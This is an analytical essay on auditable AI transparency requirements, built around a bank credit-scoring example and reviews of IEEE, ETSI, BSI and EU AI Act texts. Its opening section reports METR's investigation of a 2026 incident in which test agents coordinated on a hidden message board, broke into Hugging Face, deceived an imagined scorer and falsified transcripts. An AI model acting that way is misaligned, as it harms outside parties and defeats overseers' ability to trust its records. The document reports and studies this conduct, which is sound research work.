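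In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The records of this incident are far more detailed than those a bank is likely to keep. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

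The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited chains of thought.

The investigators could reconstruct the course of events well from these records. They could match messages to the agents that wrote them, and after trying this with a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They could also tell when the attack began, which agents coordinated it and how quickly others joined. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least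 four hours before the attack took part in it.

The records also support the claim that a false belief caused the agents' deception. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so agents that already had the expected answers could have submitted them and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to pass the imagined check by deception. Their messages and private reasoning both refer to the check, and their actions would have made little sense if they had not believed in it. This is stronger evidence than a stated reason alone, because the agents put so much unnecessary work into acting on the belief.

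METR also argues that impossible exercises drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be solved in the prescribed way. METR's explanation is plausible, but the transcripts cover only agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread 20,000 of them evenly over the exercises, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, and most of those never joined the board. An impossible exercise was therefore not enough by itself to make an agent join, and without transcripts from the agents that stayed away, the investigators could not determine why only some did.

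The agents' motives remained a matter of judgement. METR says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. It adds that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. The evidence for this is largely what the agents wrote. Their writing is more credible because they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought.

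METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that they sometimes took a long time to notice. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie, and suspected that the model described the agents too charitably.

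OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, could remove non-public information from what they published, and allowed them only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report says so. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

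The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board, but METR did not investigate this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

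Answering some of the remaining questions requires experiments as well as records. The investigators would have had to rerun the same agents without the imaginary scorer or the impossible exercises to find out whether either was necessary for the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that METR could not query because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

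## What a transparency requirement has to specify

A precise requirement in force before the attack on Hugging Face could have settled which records and models OpenAI had to keep and who could examine them.

Suppose the bank's supervisor adds the rule "The scoring system shall be transparent." Like the German protection goals, this is a goal, not a property. The bank's engineers can't tell from it exactly what to build, and an auditor can't prove a violation. A checkable requirement needs ten parts.

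| Part | In the bank's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts to be revealed | Whether the registered model scored a given application | The bank discloses whatever suits it, such as a brochure about its model |
| The observer and its abilities | An auditor with a program that checks proofs | The bank sends applicants the model's weights, which few of them can use |
| The adversary | The bank, its staff and its suppliers | The guarantee fails as soon as a bank employee edits a record |
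| The evidence and who produces it | Proofs from the bank, signed promises from a log operator | Everything the auditor knows comes from the party she is checking |
| The delay allowed | Thirty days | The bank can always claim that the answer is on its way |
| The rates of missed and false reports | At most 5 per cent of each | A check that never raises an alarm meets the requirement |
| What stays hidden, and from whom | Applicants' finances, from everyone except the auditor | The bank cites privacy to refuse disclosure, or discloses too much |
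| Who reads the evidence | The auditor, every month | Proof of a violation lies unread in a public log, as the Fina certificates did |
| What happens when evidence is absent | The bank has violated the requirement | Losing a record costs the bank less than keeping an incriminating one |
| The test that would show a violation | A declined application with no valid proof on day thirty-one | The bank and the auditor argue about what the requirement means |

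A requirement that names the adversary must also name who is trusted. If the bank, its suppliers and every log operator may collude against the auditor, she has no record she can rely on. The bank's requirement can treat the bank and its suppliers as adversaries only because it assumes that the log operator does not help them.

When violations are rare, a check with low error rates can still produce mostly false reports. Suppose an unregistered model scored ten of 10,000 applications. A check that catches 90 per cent of such cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce nine correct reports and about 100 false ones. An auditor who has investigated 50 false reports may stop investigating. The requirement therefore has to limit both missed violations and false reports, and whoever sets the limits needs an estimate of how common violations are.

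It helps to write the test first, because an engineer who cannot describe any observation that would prove a violation has usually left out another part of the requirement.

### Observers and facts in existing texts

A survey cited in *IEEE P7001* (2021) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle. The paper describes the draft of IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for autonomous systems, from toy robots to programs that recommend loans. According to the paper, such guidelines define transparency vaguely, so the standard defines it as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of an action or decision, and take a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder.

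The draft is strongest on observers. It distinguishes users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, and gives each group its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. A lending system could therefore rate high for certifiers and low for applicants, with no overall grade to hide the difference. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published levels as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. For certifiers, the lowest level requires documents showing how the manufacturer verified and validated the system, while higher levels may require source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. For the public, the lowest level requires the system to identify itself as a machine.

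At each level, an assessor decides whether the required property is demonstrably present. This is easy for a technical specification. Honesty is hard to assess because false or deceptive information does not comply, and an assessor with only the bank's own documents cannot tell whether they are false. The scope statement of the published standard, IEEE (2021), adds the principle that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. Nobody can currently guarantee that for a large neural network. The standard also excludes the transparency of one system to another, so it may not cover proofs that the bank's server sends to the auditor's program.

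Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) chose a much looser definition. In *Transparency of AI Systems*, Müller, Lazar and Heck define transparency as the provision of information about an AI system's entire life cycle and its "ecosystem", which includes the provider and the supply chain. The information should let all stakeholders assess the system for their own purposes. The definition does not aim to give access to any specific information. The BSI left it open to individual interpretation so that technical progress would not make it obsolete.

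The drawback of this durability is that no observation could refute a bank's claim to meet the definition. Müller and colleagues present the definition as a basis for later work, and they warn of "pseudo-transparency", in which a provider labels an opaque system as transparent for marketing. As a remedy, they suggest verifiable criteria and an official label. They also recommend disclosing as much as necessary and no more, which is sensible, but a requirement still has to specify who decides what is necessary.

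### Compromise recording

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used "security" for techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. They listed eight design principles for these techniques, including open design, and two more from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One of those two was compromise recording, which means that a system should record attacks even if it cannot stop them.

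Richard Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, explains their doubt by noting that an attacker who can modify a system's data may also be able to modify or destroy the record of the attack. Smith reports that event logging and auditing have nevertheless become an essential feature of every secure system. Lists of design principles have been slower to change. Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek's 2009 textbook left compromise recording out of its revised list. *Principles for Trustworthy Design of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hild, McEvilley and Winstead, 2021) lists 30 principles, including anomaly detection, but none with transparency in its name.

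The original doubt still applies to the bank. Ordinary event logging works against an outsider who never gains control of the machine that stores the log, but not against the bank's own administrators if the bank runs that machine. As a principle for transparency, compromise recording must therefore specify who the adversary is and where the evidence is kept. The system must keep its records where the party they might incriminate cannot change them unnoticed. An append-only log run by an independent operator meets this condition.

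Two of the eight main principles add other parts to the requirement. Separation of privilege means an action needs two keys held by different people, as with a safe deposit box. For evidence, this means a log entry counts only if both the bank and the log operator have signed it. Fail-safe defaults mean a system refuses access unless somebody has expressly granted it. The equivalent for transparency is to presume a violation unless the evidence shows compliance. Smith counts both principles among those that still thrive.

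He is less encouraging about psychological acceptability, the principle that security controls should match the way users think about them. He calls it an excellent goal "honored more in breach than observance". Requiring that applicants understand their refusal letters is a similar goal.

### Logs and published accuracy

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a technical specification from a European standards body, goes into more detail about records. Developers must document the system's purpose, the source and role of its data, and who is liable for each element. The specification includes templates for these records, so an assessor can easily see if an entry is missing. It is harder to tell whether an entry is any good. For example, ETSI says the statement of purpose should have only one possible interpretation, but gives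 no procedure for checking that.

The documentation must also identify which events the system logs, and each log record must contain enough information to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends ("should") but does not require ("shall") that the record include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. A system can therefore comply without logging the software version, which the bank's auditor needs most.

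ETSI does not expect a detailed record of every decision, because a fast system could overload itself by keeping one. This concern is reasonable for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, but not for a bank that makes a few thousand a month. Since the developer chooses which events to log, the bank could log only crashes and restarts, document this choice accurately, and leave the auditor unable to find out which model scored any application.

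The specification is more exact about the accuracy of the AI system's decisions. The designer must publish the expected accuracy, preferably as precision and recall. Precision is the share of positive decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant cases that the system finds. In one of ETSI's examples, 120 people have a right to enter a building, and a face-recognition system admits 98 of them and two people who have no such right. Its precision is 98/100, or 98 per cent, and its recall is 98/120, or about 82 per cent.

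A lender can measure precision on live data, but not recall. If a positive decision means predicting that an applicant will repay, precision is the share of borrowers who do repay, which the lender eventually learns. Recall also depends on how many declined applicants would have repaid, which the lender cannot observe without lending to some of them. Both figures measure how well the model decides, not how often the log omits or misreports a decision.

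ETSI says little about an operator who acts in bad faith. It describes a service that collects "irrefutable evidence" about a system's actions. Its rule on data integrity would let a recipient detect changes that a third party makes before the data arrive. This covers an intruder who alters a credit history on its way to a bank, but not a bank that falsifies its own records. ETSI also proposes assigning a trust value to each part of a system and adding up the values, but leaves how to measure them "for further study". It extends Kerckhoffs's principle to AI, expecting systems to stay secure when their design is public, but notes that methods for preventing the theft of an open model are still under development.

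### The AI Act and its unfinished standards

The European Union's AI Act is law, so its gaps matter more. It sets duties for high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. An assessor can test whether the bank's system can keep a log, but has to judge which events are relevant.

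Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. An assessor can check whether the instructions contain these items, but has to judge whether the system is "sufficiently transparent".

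If the bank buys its model, Article 13 requires the supplier to inform the bank. But if the bank develops the model for its own use, it is both provider and deployer, so the article requires it to inform only itself. Other articles give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request and give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But neither Article 12 nor Article 13 sets a deadline by which anyone outside the bank must learn anything from the logs.

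None of these duties applies to lenders yet. A regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety rules. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in designating national authorities and publishing the supporting standards. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal as changing the timing of Articles 9 to 15 but not their content.

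Two standards that bear on Article 12 could turn "relevant events" into a list, but neither was final in early June 2026. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart had gone out for comment. The European draft is Part 1 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent to their national members in May. Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lists it among the drafts in public consultation and expects a standard on quality management to appear first. Even after a standard is published, companies cannot use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the European Commission harmonises it.

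CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional measure to speed up this work. If the consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, lenders may have to use, for a while, a first version with defects that reviewers have already pointed out.

| Text | What an assessor can test | What remains a matter of judgement |
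|---|---|---|
| Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise recording | Whether the system keeps a record of attacks | Which events to record, and who reads the record |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Whether a required document or function exists for each group | Whether the information is honest and meaningful |
| ETSI's specification | Whether the documentation is complete, and whether precision meets the published figure | Which events to log, and whether a layperson understands the documentation |
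| The BSI's definition | Nothing specific | What information to provide, and how much |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Whether the system can record events automatically | Which events are relevant |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Whether the instructions contain the listed items | Whether the deployer can interpret the output |

### Six clauses for the bank

The supervisor could replace "The scoring system shall be transparent" with the following clauses.

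1. Before scoring an application, the bank enters a commitment to its contents in a log run by an independent operator. Within thirty days of declining the application, it adds a proof that the registered model produced the score. The auditor's program checks all entries every month, and a proof that is invalid, or missing on day thirty-one, is a violation.
2. Every application has a log entry, and every decision letter contains the log operator's signed promise to include it. The auditor submits 150 covert applications a year. If any of them has no entry, the bank has violated this clause.
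3. A loan officer who overrules a score signs a log entry with the reason before the letter goes out. The auditor reads 50 of these reasons each quarter and reports any that do not justify the decision.
4. Within ten days of a request, the bank scores 600 logged applications that the auditor has drawn at random, once as submitted and once with only the entry for sex changed, and proves both sets of scores. The auditor reports an effect of sex if the change alters more than six of the model's decisions.
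5. The log reveals nothing to the public about an application except when the bank entered it. The bank opens any record for the auditor within two days, and opens an applicant's own record for her.
6. Every refusal letter names one change to the application that would have led the registered model to approve it, in words the applicant can understand and act on. The auditor checks a sample of letters against the model and interviews 40 declined applicants a year.

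| Clause | Status | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Provable | The cryptography is secure, and the log operator does not collude with the bank |
| 2. Completeness | Testable, with a 4.8 per cent chance of missing a bank that omits 2 per cent of applications at random | The bank cannot recognise the covert applications |
| 3. Overrides | Provable that an override has an entry, human assessment of the reason | The letters that applicants receive match the logged decisions |
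| 4. Effect of sex | Testable, with a 4.4 per cent chance of missing an effect on 2 per cent of decisions | The bank has no influence on the auditor's random choice |
| 5. Confidentiality | Provable | The commitments stay unbroken, and the auditor keeps the records secret |
| 6. Explanation | Provable that the named change would have worked, human assessment of whether it helps | The interviewed applicants resemble the others, and interviewers apply the same standard |

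The proof in clause 1 is of little use without clause 2, because no proof about the log can rule out that a bank could run an unregistered model on applications it never logs. If the bank omits 2 per cent of applications at random, the chance that all 150 of the auditor's covert applications appear in the log, so that the auditor detects no omission, is $0.98^{150}$, or about 4.8 per cent. The chance is higher if the bank omits only applications of a kind that the auditor does not imitate. Genuine applicants can also use the signed promise in the letter to detect an omission, provided that some of them check.

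In clause 4, the numbers 600 and six come from limits on both kinds of error. Let $p$ be the share of the bank's applications for which changing the entry for sex would change the model's decision, and let $X$ be the number of changed decisions in the sample. Then

$$\Pr(X \le 6 \mid p = 0.02) \approx 0.044, \qquad \Pr(X > 6 \mid p = 0.005) \approx 0.033.$$

An effect on 2 per cent of decisions therefore goes undetected 4.4 per cent of the time, while an effect on only 0.5 per cent triggers a report 3.3 per cent of the time. For values of $p$ in between, the effect may or may not trigger a report. A supervisor who wants to narrow this range needs a larger sample.

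A bank whose model treats women worse than men does not violate clause 4, as long as it supplies the proofs on time. The clause guarantees that the auditor learns about a large effect, and discrimination law determines what happens next. Separating the two makes the clause easier to enforce, because a missing proof is a violation whether or not the model is fair.

A program can make the comparison that clause 3 requires. If the logged score is above the bank's threshold but the bank refused the applicant, there must be a signed override. The clause does not cover an officer who agrees with the score for a bad reason, or one who persuades an applicant to understate her income before the model scores her application.

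The guarantee in clause 5 has an exception for time because the log has to show when each entry arrived. If a village branch gets one application a week, a neighbour may be able to work out who applied from the date alone. Logging the applications of all branches in one daily batch would largely remove this leak and delay the auditor by at most a day. Clause 1 would then have to bar the bank from scoring an application until its batch is in the log.

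### Compliance without insight

Detailed requirements make it easy for organisations to meet the wording but miss the purpose. A bank could employ people to satisfy six clauses while its customers and its supervisor understood its lending no better than before. In *A Never-Ending Story*, Leite (2023) lists the rush to formalise among the major misunderstandings about software requirements, because engineers often settle the wording when they only partly understand what it refers to.

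He illustrates this with a dialogue by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. One speaker formalises the rule that everyone who enrols in a course is a student. The other doubts that only students enrol, and the first replies that by "student" he means anyone who enrols. This makes his formula true by definition, so it no longer describes who attends the university.

The bank's clauses have the same weakness wherever they rely on a definition. Suppose the bank puts a short questionnaire on its website that advises some visitors not to apply. These people never submit an application, so the bank never declines them and has nothing to log. It complies with all six clauses, although a second, unexamined model may be making many of its decisions. The bank can also abuse the term "registered". If it can register a separate model for every district, it can prove that a registered model scored each application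 and still apply different rules to different districts.

A vague requirement can be violated, although the usual objection to vagueness is that it cannot. Courts regularly decide whether someone has taken reasonable care, and a supervisor could rule that a system is not "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13. But such a ruling comes after the event and depends on who makes it. Until then the bank cannot know whether it complies, and an auditor cannot prove that it does not. A precise clause also makes evasion easier to identify. Once someone notices the questionnaire, the supervisor can extend "application" to anyone who enters an income on the bank's website. Under the one-sentence rule, the bank could maintain that its website was transparent.

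The objection hardly affects clauses 1, 2 and 5, apart from the definitions. A valid proof that the registered model produced a score establishes exactly the fact the auditor wanted, so the bank cannot provide the proof while withholding the fact. The same is true where a clause requires a log entry to exist or a record to stay hidden.

Clause 4 is easier to get around, because a model that ignores the entry for sex but penalises part-time work would pass the auditor's test. The supervisor could add tests for part-time work and other likely proxies for sex, but would have to think of each one in advance.

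The objection is strongest against clauses 3 and 6. Loan officers may soon learn that "insufficient security" satisfies the auditor and write it every time they overrule a score. A refusal letter could truthfully tell an applicant who earns €30,000 that the model would have approved her if she earned €400,000. The supervisor could limit the size of the change a letter may name, but for some applicants no small change would be enough, and the bank could overuse the exception it would need for them. Leite notes that requirements engineers speak of "satisficing" such qualities, Herbert Simon's term for finding a good enough solution when nobody can reach the best one. Letting an auditor reject useless reasons and letters will probably achieve more than adding detail to these two clauses.

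This is also a reason to keep the original sentence alongside the clauses. "The scoring system shall be transparent" cannot serve as a test, but it can guide the supervisor in interpreting words such as "application" and in revising the clauses on a fixed date. Leite holds that requirements inevitably change, and Müller and colleagues chose an open definition for the same reason. Each revision should draw on public complaints as well as the log, because the log does not include people whom the questionnaire turned away.
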